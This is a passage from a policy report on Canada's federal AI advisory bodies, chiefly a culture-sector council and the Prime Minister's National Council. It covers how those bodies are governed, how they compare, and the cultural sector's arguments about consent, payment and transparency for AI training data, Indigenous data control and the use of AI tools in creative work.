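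The council will meet every six months, according to the CLC's account of the Banff summit, the only source found for the schedule. The CLC was right about the number of members, which makes its account more credible, but the ministers may have changed the schedule since March. If they have not, the second meeting is due around May 2027.

Two meetings a year is not many for this subject. In the six months before the council first met, the government published AI for All, launched the National Council and presented a budget. A council meeting twice a year could have met before all three and not again until after them. Members might also work by email or in small groups between meetings, and the phrase "ongoing advice" suggests that the ministers expect some such work.

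Canadian Heritage says membership will rotate to give the council a broad range of expertise as new issues arise. But rotating members too quickly could weaken the council. With meetings every six months, someone who served for a year would attend two or three, hardly enough to follow a proposal from first discussion to a decision by the ministers.

### What is still unknown

The sources read up to 6 December 2026 did not answer the following questions, though the government may have published some of the answers elsewhere:

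- Does the council have formal terms of reference, and can its members choose their own topics?
- Is there a chair, or do the ministers or their officials run the meetings?
- How long do members serve, and who chooses their replacements?
- Does the government pay them, or cover only their expenses?
- What must members declare about their financial interests, and when must they leave a discussion?
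- Does the council have a budget or staff, for example to commission research?
- Will the government publish the council's advice or minutes, and must the ministers reply to its advice?

Pay could affect who can serve on the council. Wilhelm noted that people at the Banff summit had to cover their own transport and give up three days, which was a lot to ask in a sector with many self-employed and poorly paid workers. Trade association staff can attend a council meeting as part of their jobs, but a freelance songwriter may lose a day's income, so an unpaid council would probably keep drawing its members from organizations.

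Rules on conflicts of interest also matter because several members' organizations have a stake in licensing. Banning interested members would be impractical, but the government could require them to declare their interests publicly and stay out of discussions about particular grants.

Publication may matter most for people outside the council. The government has a precedent, since it published rules for the general AI advisory council it created in 2019. If the culture council's advice stays private, a songwriter can see what the ministers do about licensing but not whether the council recommended it.

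## How it relates to the Prime Minister's National Council and other federal AI advisers

The culture council is one of at least six bodies the federal government has set up since 2019 to advise it on AI. The most prominent is the National Council, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched almost seven weeks before Miller and Solomon named the culture council's members. Both councils advise on AI for All, but a search in early December 2026 found no document connecting them.

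### The National Council

Carney announced the National Council on 2 October 2026. Its job is to give "independent, practical advice" on Canada's AI transformation and on how AI for All should evolve, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its subjects include faster AI adoption, "national champions" (Canadian companies able to compete abroad), computing infrastructure under Canadian control, AI safety and the protection of democracy. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, supports it. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for policy decisions, so the National Council, like the culture council, can only advise.

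It has 13 members, including one ex officio member, who sits because of another post. The government published their names without job titles, so the roles below come mainly from Alex Riehl's report for BetaKit and from BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026).

| Member | Role |
|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Professor at the University of Toronto; co-founder of the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners |
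| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher; founder of the Mila institute |
| Sanja Fidler | Computer scientist at the University of Toronto; former head of a lab at the chip company Nvidia |
| John Graham | Chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests the money of the Canada Pension Plan |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and governance |
| Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder of Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm |
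| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey |
| Valérie Pisano | Chief executive of Mila |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senator; Carney's former principal secretary |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser |
| Louis Vachon | Former head of National Bank of Canada |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
| Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | Chief executive of the federal Digital Transformation Agency |

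None of the 13 comes from the cultural sector. The closest is Pisano, who was once Chief Talent Officer at Cirque du Soleil, according to ISED's *Member biographies*. Pisano now runs Mila, an AI institute that is helping the government with its cultural data strategy.

AI by All, the campaign for civil society seats, sorted the National Council's members by sector. It found that government, academia, finance, technology, AI research and consulting were well represented, but that no seat was clearly designated for a civil society or community organization. In its open letter, AI by All asks for seats for labour, disability communities, youth, independent media and others, and for a separate process designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments. It does not name artists or cultural organizations among these groups.

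The Prime Minister's Office told The Canadian Press that Carney would "play an active role" in setting the agenda, paying particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. AI and culture is one of those areas. The culture council reports to two ministers because neither covers the subject alone, and ISED and Canadian Heritage also share responsibility for copyright policy. Carney could therefore ask the National Council to discuss AI training or licensing, and it would do so without anyone from the cultural sector present.

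Carney helps choose the questions, which also qualifies the promise of independent advice. His department supplies the staff, and the members include his former principal secretary and the head of a federal agency. Members can still give unwelcome answers. *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) notes, for example, that Bengio has called on governments to do more about catastrophic risks from AI. A prime minister is also more likely to read the answer to a question he has asked, an advantage few advisory bodies have.

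Several members have a financial interest in the success of Canadian AI companies, much as some culture council members do in licensing. Agrawal and Jacobs, for example, both co-founded firms that invest in AI. This doesn't necessarily make their advice wrong, but they are likely to notice what a new rule would cost a start-up sooner than how it would help a songwriter.

### The two councils compared

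| | Culture council | National Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced the members | Miller and Solomon | Carney |
| Whom it advises | The government, through both ministers, and the cultural sector | The government |
| Subject | Carrying out AI for All in the cultural sector | The evolution of the whole strategy, and issues that cut across it |
| Members | 12 named members, each listed with an organization | 13, listed by name only |
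| Who sets the agenda | Not announced | Carney has an "active role" |
| Support | Not announced | A small team in the Privy Council Office |
| Stage reached | Ministers convened the first meeting on 19 November 2026 | Carney named the members on 2 October 2026 |

No one sits on both councils, and no document found by early December 2026 ranks one above the other or requires them to share advice. In its overview of the federal AI advisory bodies, ISED says the National Council will complement the older ones and "build on, rather than replace" their work. The overview does not mention the culture council, though ISED may have written it before the ministers named that council's members. The two councils appear to advise separately on the same strategy.

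The two councils may not have equal influence. The National Council has staff at the centre of government and a prime minister interested in its agenda, while the culture council has two ministers who must persuade their colleagues.

The two councils also have different mandates. Canadian Heritage wants the culture council to guide the strategy's implementation, while the National Council advises on both its implementation and its evolution. Only the National Council therefore has an explicit mandate to discuss changes to the strategy, such as adding the missing section on copyright. If its members thought that paying for training data would hold back national champions, they could advise against that section without hearing from publishers.

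That is only a possibility, and informal contacts may prevent it. Amii, for instance, has a member on the culture council, and its chief executive, Cam Linke, sits on the general Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2019. But such contacts depend on who happens to know whom, and they favour research institutes over writers' groups.

### The older advisory bodies

Three other bodies were advising the government on AI before either council existed. One of them, the AI Strategy Task Force, has finished its work.

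| Body | Started | Members | Whom it advises | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 council) | 2019 | 11 | The industry minister and the government | Four to six a year |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | Early 2025 | 10 | The industry minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Every six to eight weeks |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | 28 | The government, on the new strategy | Ended after the strategy's launch in June 2026 |

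The law firm Dentons says ISED led the 2019 council from the start, in partnership with the Privy Council Office and other departments. The government renewed the council in March 2025 under two new co-chairs, Diane Gutiw of the technology company CGI and Olivier Blais of Moov AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). Its members now include the heads of Canada's three national AI institutes and executives from Canadian Tire and Cohere. Cohere develops large AI models, and no such developer sits on the culture council, where people might most want to question one about its training data.

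The 2019 council has a few links to culture besides Pisano's. Glenda Crisp, who heads the Vector Institute in Toronto, sits on the boards of OCAD University and *The Globe and Mail*, a national newspaper. Natiea Vinson, chief executive of the First Nations Technology Council, founded a service that helps people discover Indigenous content. But none of the 11 members holds a seat for the cultural sector, which is why the heritage committee wanted to add two such seats.

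Bengio chairs the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which consists mostly of university researchers. It advises on emerging risks and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research priorities. The rules in ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* require at least one member to also belong to the 2019 council. Bengio and Elissa Strome of the research organization CIFAR are the two members who belong to both. The culture council and the National Council have no formal link of this kind.

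Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders* that Solomon named 26 people to the AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 and gave them 30 days to make proposals on research, adoption, investment, safety, skills and infrastructure. Each member was to gather ideas from their professional network. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that this "sounds a lot like insider networking", according to the radio station CKOM. Cultural groups had a particular reason to share that concern, because a venture capitalist or a dean of engineering was unlikely to have musicians in their network.

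Criticism did change the membership slightly. In a 2025 essay for Policy Options, an organizer of an open letter described how 60 people had called for real representation of Black Canadians in AI policymaking. The government then added a Black university student to the task force. The organizer did not object to the student's inclusion, but thought the timing and nature of the appointment made it look like a reactive gesture.

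Other groups have also sought councils. BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says* reports that Solomon met more than a dozen unions in spring 2026 and promised an AI and Labour Advisory Council, which his office described as a "standing consultation mechanism" between labour and the AI ministry. Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that a coalition of social-sector leaders had asked for a Civil Society and Communities Council to sit alongside the task force. The civil society council does not appear to exist.

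The government responded similarly to culture and labour. After each sector raised concerns, ministers gave it a separate forum instead of a seat on the National Council, which has the widest mandate. A separate forum is a real improvement on having none, but it lets the National Council discuss the whole strategy without either sector.

### What published rules look like

Much of what is still unknown about the culture council is public for the 2019 council. The main rules appear in ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*:

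- **Terms:** The industry minister appoints individual members for two years and can renew them for two more.
- **Pay:** Individual members serve as volunteers.
- **Independence:** Individual members must give their own advice and may not represent their employers. Ex officio members may express their organization's views, but may not use the position for its gain.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Members should withdraw from a discussion where necessary, and the minutes must record it.
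- **Running the council:** The minister chooses co-chairs from among the members. ISED provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda with them.
- **Publication:** ISED writes summaries of the meetings, which it may publish. Both the council and ISED must approve a report before it comes out.

The rule on publication limits the council's independence, since ISED can block a report that criticizes its own policies. The culture council could avoid this if its ministers promised to publish its advice within a fixed time, whether or not they agreed with it.

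The culture council would find the rule on independence hard to copy, because several of its members are most useful when they speak for their organizations. The ministers could adopt the distinction between individual and ex officio members, and say publicly which members speak for an organization.

The 2019 council's mandate also covers culture, which it lists among "broader societal issues" such as labour markets, democracy and national security. The rules allow ISED to set up working groups after consulting the council, so ISED would not have needed to change the rules or found a new council to create the working group on culture that the heritage committee recommended.

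Such a group would probably not have had much attention from the full council. As of August 2026, ISED's *Meeting summaries* covered 11 meetings held between November 2021 and June 2025. None mentions copyright or the arts. Intellectual property came up twice, in discussions of research security and of draft European rules. The summaries are short, and culture may have entered the mandate after most of the meetings. Still, they offer little sign that a general AI council would have taken up the sector's complaints without pressure.

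The published rules did not ensure a steady record of advice. ISED posted five meeting summaries for 2023, none for 2024 and one for 2025, although the current rules call for four to six meetings a year. The senior official chairing the November 2023 meeting thanked members for their work "throughout the term", and the government did not announce a renewed council until March 2025, so the council may have had no active members for much of the time in between.

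### Whether earlier advice reached policy

The 2019 council's advice on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is the clearest case of advice that did not become law. The government had proposed the act, part of Bill C-27, to regulate high-impact AI systems. In February 2023, council members questioned whether the bill covered collective harms and whether it addressed misuse enough. Some worried that two years was too long to wait for the first rules to take effect. At an April meeting attended by the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, members called for faster regulation and discussed campaigning publicly for the bill.

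The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The government has since chosen narrower laws, including Bill C-36 on privacy and Bill C-34 on online safety, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 consultation paper. The council's expertise and the presence of a minister at its meetings were not enough to produce a law, though the council can hardly be blamed for when the session ended. Its members had also relayed start-ups' fears about the cost of compliance, so the government did not have a single clear recommendation to follow.

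Advice on AI literacy fared better, but progress was slow. In November 2021, a working group of the council recommended public campaigns to help people understand AI. By June 2023, the council supported the group's proposals, and its co-chairs were preparing a letter to the minister. In AI for All, published in June 2026, the Government of Canada promised free AI literacy training for everyone, including a million students starting college or university. This promise had the same aim as the working group's recommendation but came more than four and a half years later. The government also had newer reasons to act, such as an international study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy. The council may therefore have helped, but we cannot tell how much from the record.

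The task force's ideas had a quicker route into policy. When Agrawal joined the National Council, Riehl recalled that Agrawal had suggested "moonshot" AI projects ambitious enough to drive the building of wider infrastructure. The strategy, released about eight months after Solomon appointed the task force, included an AI Missions Program for large projects that serve the public. The program only partly matches Agrawal's suggestion, because the government described its missions mainly in terms of public benefit and began with health care. The task force's 28 members also wrote 32 reports, so the strategy was bound to resemble some of their proposals.

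Timing probably explains part of the difference. The task force advised officials while they were still drafting a strategy, whereas the 2019 council's advice on literacy had no such document to go into. The culture council began work after officials had finished the strategy, so its position is closer to that of the 2019 council. It would do well to focus on decisions the government has not yet made, which may include labelling.

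### An illustration: labelling AI-generated songs

As a hypothetical example, the culture council could recommend that music streaming services label AI-generated songs. ISED reported in its consultation paper that AI-generated tracks imitating well-known musicians were reaching millions of listeners, and asked whether Canadians should be able to tell when content comes from AI. The department had not decided whether to act.

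The proposal requires a definition of an AI-generated song, which is hard to write. ISED gave the example of a musician who uses AI to make a backing track and then sings over it. Labelling that song "AI-generated" could mislead listeners about the voice, but leaving it unlabelled would hide the source of the instruments. The government could require AI companies to mark files when their systems create them, or require streaming services to display a label when listeners find the song.

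Several bodies could advise on parts of the problem:

| Question | Who could advise | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI in a song calls for a label? | The culture council, with its members from music and film | ISED, for voluntary guidance; Parliament, for a legal definition |
| Can software detect the mark reliably after someone edits the file? | The 2019 council, which discussed watermarking in 2023, and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | ISED or a standards body |
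| Should foreign AI companies face the same duty? | The National Council, because the answer affects trade and Canadian companies | Cabinet, and Parliament if the duty needs a new law |
| Who checks the labels and punishes false ones? | Any of these bodies | Parliament, unless an existing regulator already has the power |

Solomon and ISED could publish guidance on voluntary labels without waiting for Parliament, as the government did with a code of conduct for developers of advanced generative AI. Voluntary labelling could start quickly, but the people who upload fake songs by famous singers would be the least likely to follow the guidance.

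A legal duty would take longer and involve more people. Ministers would need cabinet's agreement to introduce a bill, and Parliament would have to pass it. If they tried to use broadcasting law, Miller's department would lead on policy and the federal broadcasting regulator might write the detailed rules. Bill C-34 would create another regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. But ISED describes the bill as dealing with social media, chatbots and harmful content, so it would not obviously cover a harmless, unlabelled song.

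The advisers could disagree about labelling AI music. Musicians on the culture council's side might want a label whenever AI produces the lead vocal. The National Council might worry that only Canadian companies would comply, a problem the strategy left open, according to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq. Safety researchers might warn that people can remove watermarks. ISED also raised the concern that listeners may ignore labels that appear everywhere or, if labelling is patchy, assume that any unlabelled song is human work.

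All of these objections could be right at once. Solomon and Miller would have to weigh them, probably with Carney, since the issue involves more than one department.

### Whether so many councils help

The case for several councils rests on expertise. Carney's government argued when it announced the National Council that AI now affects so many parts of life that understanding it takes "an increasingly wide range of expertise and experience". No group of a dozen people could cover national security, pension investment, union contracts and music royalties. The 2019 council's record supports this argument, because culture was in its mandate but its meeting summaries don't mention any discussion of copyright or the arts. A specialist council will at least discuss them, and its members can spot practical problems, such as the singer with an AI backing track, before officials turn a vague idea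 into a rule.

The case against having so many advisers is that it becomes harder to see who is responsible for what. Each council can assume that another is handling a difficult question. A minister who dislikes one council's answer can wait for a more convenient one elsewhere, then truthfully say that the government listened to experts. Ministers and departments are still legally accountable for their decisions, but the public has a harder time holding them to account when five continuing councils may have given conflicting advice that nobody outside government has read.

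The greater risk for the cultural sector is isolation. Publishers and musicians now have a council where they can explain their problems to each other and to two sympathetic ministers, but a different group advises on the direction of the whole strategy. A simple remedy would be shared membership, for which the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group already has a rule. If at least one culture council member also sat on the National Council, its other members would hear the sector's arguments before advising Carney. At present they will hear them only if Miller, Solomon or Carney chooses to pass them on.

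## The case for permission, payment and control of cultural data

Most organized groups in the cultural sector would advise either council that AI developers should ask before they train on a work, pay for it and disclose what they have used. The CDCE, which has more than 50 member organizations, calls this ART, for authorization, remuneration and transparency. The music rights society SOCAN, the newspaper association News Media Canada and the book publishers' associations make much the same case, and the heritage committee used the acronym in its first recommendation. The culture council will hear the argument because McGuffin's Music Publishers Canada belongs to the CDCE.

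### From consent to adoption

Erin Finlay of Access Copyright, which licenses the copying of books and articles, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that "AI models do not create from nothing." Finlay argued that AI companies profit from copying human work without permission. John Illingworth of the Association of Canadian Publishers added that a language model is only as good as the works used to train it. Publishers think a company should need permission to use a novel that helps make its product valuable, just as a film studio would.

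Supporters of ART believe the law already requires permission. Desrochers and Degen told a Senate committee in April that industrial users must get permission under the Copyright Act, so Canada doesn't need a new consent mechanism (*Statement by Marie-Julie Desrochers and John Degen*, 2026). Degen runs the Writers' Union of Canada and is the CDCE's vice-president. The heritage committee had instead urged the government to "establish" a consent requirement. If Parliament did so, a developer being sued could argue that it had no earlier duty to ask.

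Rights holders also reject an opt-out system like the European Union's, in which developers may copy a work for analysis unless its owner reserves the rights in a form that software can read. Music Canada, a trade association for record labels, told the heritage committee that songs circulate on many platforms that musicians don't control. A notice on a singer's own website doesn't cover copies elsewhere or bring payment for past use.

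A requirement to get permission is of little use unless developers disclose which works they copy. A songwriter who suspects that a developer copied her songs has to prove it, but the developer has the evidence. She also can't sell a licence if she doesn't know who needs one. SOCAN's lawyer, Julia Werneburg, made both points to the Senate committee, according to SOCAN Magazine.

Some developers object that a list of training data would give away trade secrets. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada replied that people can know the ingredients of a Pepsi without knowing how to make one. McGuffin told the heritage committee about leaked datasets of specific YouTube links, sorted by genre and artist. That suggests some companies keep usable records, but the example comes from a study by an international confederation of music publishers and is little evidence about the rest of the industry.

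Without disclosure, outsiders have to infer what went into a model from what it produces. Researchers at McGill University tested four major models on 2,267 Canadian news stories, according to paNOW's *AI systems use Canadian journalism but seldom cite media sources* (2026). The models' answers showed a great deal of knowledge about Canadian events but included no source about 82 per cent of the time. The researchers called this knowledge "consistent with" training on Canadian reporting. Publishers want a list of training sources because a model could also have learned some of the same facts from other websites.

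The argument for payment is that income gives creators time to make new work. Creators say they lose twice, first when a developer trains on their work for free and again when the resulting songs or books compete with theirs. The CDCE says the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 per cent of its new uploads. Upload counts don't measure listening, but Rogers told the heritage committee that people fake listens to AI-generated tracks, which shrinks the pool of money that services share among musicians.

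A study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, forecast how much income creators could lose to AI by 2028. The CDCE gives the figure as 20 per cent, while a committee witness gave it as 24 per cent. CISAC has an interest in the result, and the forecast covers income, not the number of works. Lower pay would probably mean fewer full-time artists, but some people would still write songs in their spare time.

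Rights holders therefore conclude that the government should settle permission, payment and disclosure before it urges the sector to adopt AI. Many people at the Banff summit agreed. According to the Government of Canada's report on the summit, participants saw a lack of trust, more than a lack of interest, as the barrier to adoption. But distrust has not stopped everyone. About half of the heritage committee's witnesses saw benefits in AI tools, and McGuffin said music publishers already use them to find suitable songs in their catalogues. The demand to settle the rules first is better understood as a claim about fairness than as a description of what holds back adoption.

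### What the groups asked for after AI for All

*News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026), from The Canadian Press, quotes Paul Deegan, the head of News Media Canada, as complaining that "the word 'copyright' didn't appear once." The CDCE said the focus of Ottawa's strategy on digital sovereignty neglected cultural sovereignty, but it welcomed the $50 million Creative Technology Program, which it said would run for five years. SOCAN was pleased that the government recognized the need to identify AI-generated content, but called this only a first step.

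Stephens, a supporter of copyright, was almost relieved by the silence on the issue, and suggested in *Canada’s National AI Strategy “AI for All”* that it might be better than a passing promise of wider access to copyrighted works.

The groups then set out what they wanted instead. The CDCE published the most complete list on 14 July 2026, in *For a Sovereign AI in Canada*.

| Request | Who made it | What the government would have to do |
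|---|---|---|
| Rule out a text and data mining exception | CDCE, News Media Canada, SOCAN | Make a public commitment |
| Make developers disclose their training data | CDCE, SOCAN | Pass a law |
| Label AI-generated content | CDCE, SOCAN | Pass a law |
| Attach copyright conditions to public money | CDCE for funding, News Media Canada for government purchasing | Change the terms of grants and contracts |
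| Support a new UNESCO protocol on culture in the digital environment | CDCE | Keep up its existing support in international talks |

The public commitment would be the easiest to deliver. Desrochers told The Canadian Press that it would open the way to a licensing market. A developer who expects Parliament to make training free has a good reason to wait, and McGuffin accused AI companies of waiting. Australia's government ruled out an exception in October 2025, and Desrochers and Deegan cited it as a model. The CDCE said in June that Britain had abandoned its proposed exception, but its July paper describes the decision more cautiously, as a postponement of any reform.

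Such a commitment would leave a large gap, because Canada's fair dealing rules already allow some uses of works without permission, for purposes such as research and private study. If a judge decided that AI training qualifies, developers would not need a new exception, and rights holders would lose even if the government kept its commitment.

Conditions on public money wouldn't need a new statute. Deegan wants companies on the government's list of AI suppliers to promise not to use content without permission, and he singled out "national champions" such as Cohere, which a group of publishers is suing in the United States. The CDCE would require companies that receive public support to comply with copyright law and to use protected works only with permission and payment. The second requirement matters because a developer that considers its training lawful could agree to the first without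 changing anything. Neither proposal would bind a foreign company that doesn't take Canadian grants or sell to the government.

Newspapers also risk disappearing from Google's search results if they block its crawler, the software that copies web pages, because the same crawler gathers material for both search and AI. Before the strategy was released, News Media Canada asked in *Canadians Want Federal Government to Halt Theft of News Content* for a Competition Bureau study that could lead to separate crawlers. Global News reported that Britain's competition regulator has since ordered Google to let news sites keep their content out of its AI search summaries.

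### The 71 per cent survey

News Media Canada published its requests with a survey in which 71 per cent of Canadians wanted the government to act against AI companies that take and repackage news without permission or payment. Totum Research surveyed 2,404 adults online for the association between December 2025 and January 2026. Forty-four per cent agreed strongly, according to *Canadians overwhelmingly favour federal intervention over alleged news theft* (Knight, 2026).

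The question's wording probably increased support for government action. Pollsters told respondents that AI companies were "allegedly taking news content from publishers without permission or compensation", then asked whether the government should "do something" to prevent it. They presented the publishers' complaint but not the developers' reply, and didn't ask respondents to weigh any drawbacks, such as less useful AI tools. The reported two-point margin of error doesn't account for the effects of wording.

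Global News later described the 71 per cent as people who don't want AI to reuse news without consent and compensation, which is close to the survey question but not the same. The survey is decent evidence that the public sympathizes with newspapers, but much weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because "something" could mean anything from a label to a ban. The survey also didn't cover music, films or novels.

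### Community control and the OCAP principles

A newspaper can license its articles because it owns them, but many Indigenous songs and stories have no owner that copyright law would recognize. Indigenous groups therefore argue separately for community control.

Suppose that in 1975 a linguist recorded an elder of a First Nation telling a traditional story in the nation's language, and that a university still has the tapes. A developer now wants them to train a speech model. The four OCAP principles would apply as follows:

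| Principle | What it would mean for the tapes |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The community collectively owns the knowledge on the tapes, even if the university owns the reels. |
| Control | The community decides whether the developer may use the recordings, and for what. |
| Access | Community members can hear and copy the recordings, wherever they are. |
| Possession | The community keeps the recordings itself or chooses who does, so that it can enforce its decisions. |

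Under copyright law, the rights in the recording would probably belong to whoever arranged it, perhaps the linguist or the university. The story may be too old to have a known author, and nobody can own copyright in a language's vocabulary or grammar, which a speech model also learns. The university might therefore be able to license the recording without asking the community. Once the copyright expired, the developer wouldn't need a licence. In an essay on traditional knowledge, Won attributes the problem to the law's Western ideas of individual ownership and limited terms.

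Claiming copyright can even make things worse. In some communities, particular families or clans have held the exclusive right to sing certain songs for many generations. Copyrighting such a song to protect it would expose it to commercial exploitation, according to *Legal Protection for Indigenous Traditional Knowledges*, an online teaching text. Copyright can be sold and eventually expires, and the family may not want either to happen to its right to the song.

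Under this argument, payment alone is not enough, because a community may want to refuse use permanently or allow it only in its own schools. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which ARMA Magazine's *Copyright Law and Indigenous Intellectual Property Rights for Canadian Archivists* quotes, supports that position by recognizing a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions. OCAP is not a law, however, so a First Nation often depends on agreements with the institutions that hold its recordings.

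Archita Ghosh of the film company Rezolution Pictures told the heritage committee how hard it is to keep control of cultural data. The company needed respectful images for the documentary *Red Fever* and found none in stock libraries or through existing AI platforms, so it built a small collection with the consent of the artists whose work it used. Yet Ghosh said the decades of research used to train the platform had "disappeared into the AI abyss", with no reference to the communities that had contributed.

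Misrepresentation is another concern. In CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026), experts warned that dictionaries and elders' teachings generated by AI and circulating online could harm efforts to revive Indigenous languages. The Indigenous Screen Office asked the heritage committee for a ban on using AI to gather and generate material about Indigenous identity, ceremonies, traditions and history. This request goes well beyond those of the publishers, because no licence fee would make such use acceptable.

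A ban that broad could also restrict Indigenous artists. The Office itself noted that they already use AI for writing, editing and special effects. Members of a community may also disagree about who can give consent on its behalf. But communities can keep control of their data and still use AI. Desrochers told the committee that the Heritage Lab is building a closed model from Inuktitut material used in schools. The communities are developing the system themselves, to help with translation and to revive the language.

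### Languages with too little training data

French-speaking minorities often have the opposite worry, that AI systems contain too little of their culture. Marc-Olivier Ducharme, who works on AI with artists in Quebec, told the committee that current models could mimic his French but not understand his culture. He thought Acadians, the French-speaking communities of Atlantic Canada, were worse off because developers had collected less of their material. Véronique Guèvremont, another witness, said that training collections overrepresent English-language and Western culture. Less common forms of expression tend to drop out because models reproduce the average patterns in their data.

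Marie-Christine Morin, who heads the federation of French-language cultural groups outside Quebec, wants developers to train models in French on representative material from its communities. Quebec's English-language community papers face a slightly different problem, because AI systems have plenty of English to learn from but perhaps very little local news, such as coverage of a school closure in the Eastern Townships.

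Such outlets risk being left out of AI answers if they withhold permission. Nikita Roy, who trains journalists to use AI, told the committee that ChatGPT showed foreign coverage instead of news from the Canadian publishers suing OpenAI. Michael Geist, a law professor who favours an exception, warns of "AI without Canada" if access becomes too difficult. Stephens replies that developers want good Canadian material and will pay for it once they can't take it for free. That is plausible for a national newspaper's archive, but a weekly with a few thousand readers has much less to bargain with.

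Small outlets could pool their material in a data trust, a body that holds data for a community and sets the terms of use. Morin's federation has a prototype, Culturepédia, though her colleague Sven Buridans told the committee that it was vulnerable to budget cuts. The committee recommended federal support for such trusts. O'Farrell, who represents minority-language media on the culture council, should be able to judge whether local papers would join one.

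### Whether the money would reach artists

The CDCE says it represents more than 350,000 creators and 3,000 cultural businesses, but their interests diverge when there are licence fees to divide. The Writers' Union of Canada wants publishing contracts to recognize that AI training rights belong to the author, give the author a larger share of any licence fee, and require the author's agreement before any licence is granted. Publishers belong to the same coalition, and ART doesn't settle how they and authors should divide rights and fees.

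Employees may get nothing from licensing, because a studio normally owns the copyright in what its animators draw at work, so a developer would pay the studio. In a submission to ISED's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a union of animation and games workers warned that studio managers often hope to cut costs by automating work with AI. An animator at such a studio would gain more from a clause in a union contract than from a licence between the studio and a developer.

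Some artists want payment without a permission rule. Eric Chan, a digital artist, told the heritage committee that AI training would probably count as fair dealing. But he suggested recording copyrights on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that can trace sources, so that artists might earn money from what an AI model generates. Under a permission rule, Chan could still let developers use his own art, as the coalition's members could point out. But the rule could make AI tools trained on other people's work, from which he also benefits, scarcer or more expensive.

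The payments may also be small. If developers paid a hypothetical $50 million a year for Canadian works, divided equally among the CDCE's 350,000 creators, each would receive about $143 before costs and publishers' shares. Jonathan Roberge, the researcher on AI in French, told the committee that licensed music streaming had not given artists enough to live on. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié, who runs an AI governance group, doubted that the market would last, because AI was relying less and less on human content.

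One way to divide the money is to base payments on how much each song or recording influenced an AI-generated track. SOCAN has made Musical AI an approved technology partner for software that estimates this influence. This method would be fairer than equal shares if the estimates are reliable, but it would probably direct most of the money to songs that are already famous. The partnership also gives Power, Musical AI's chief executive, another interest to declare when the culture council discusses licensing.

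Supporters of ART ask for voluntary licences, though they don't claim that these would give every artist a living. A poet who finds $143 insulting could refuse it and keep her poems out of the next model. She would still need a settlement or a court ruling for poems that developers have already used.

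## The case for wider use of AI and for freedom to train on existing works

Many creators who want developers to pay for training do not oppose AI itself. According to the CDCE's *Report on the Reflection Day*, John Degen of the Writers' Union said at the coalition's preparatory day in February that he had done research related to machine learning in which nobody digitized a work without permission. He complained that people treat authors who ask about their rights as fearful or uninformed.

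People often confuse the claim that artists and cultural organizations gain from using AI with the claim that developers should be free to train AI on existing works without asking. Degen could agree that artists gain from AI and still oppose training without permission. A university librarian might support the freedom to train because she wants researchers to be able to analyse a million articles by computer, but have no opinion on AI-generated art.

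### Tools designed with artists

Ubisoft's research lab, La Forge, is a strong Canadian example of the first claim. Yves Jacquier, now a member of the culture council, founded it in 2016 to bring game creators and academic researchers together, according to Future of StoryTelling's *Yves Jacquier*. When Ubisoft helped set up a university chair on responsible AI in games, Jacquier told Mila that new tools should aim at "assisting the creators at scale and not the creation". On this view, an artist still decides what a castle looks like, and software helps fill a large game world with castles.

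One La Forge project generates two-dimensional images. Artists and researchers built it together, partly from Ubisoft's own data, so that artists could try out ideas faster and do less repetitive work. The lab says that developers can adapt such models with very little data, which would put them within reach of smaller studios. These claims come from Ubisoft's description of a talk at GDC, a games industry conference. The description gives no figures for the time saved.

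Ubisoft's chief executive has said the company uses generative AI "in all our studios and offices", according to GamesRadar+'s *Joining Valve's Gabe Newell at the altar of AI*. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026), writing for Statistics Canada, estimated that more than 70 per cent of jobs in making and publishing video games involve many tasks that AI could do and relatively few in which it would mainly help the worker. They measured what is technically possible and did not account for employers' plans.

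The makers of *Rebelles*, a television series on the French-language channel TFO, use AI to produce variations of archival images for short videos aimed at young people. Chloé Sondervorst, a CBC/Radio-Canada producer who described the series at the CDCE's event, said the makers stress that the work still takes patience and expertise.

David Cropley, an Australian professor of engineering innovation, argued at the same event that the best work will remain human. He defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, and reasons that a language model cannot score highly on both because its most effective answers tend to be the most probable ones, while a novel answer is by definition improbable. This argument overlooks the person using the model. A phrase that is rare in writing as a whole can still be the most probable response to a very unusual request.

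### How much the sector uses AI

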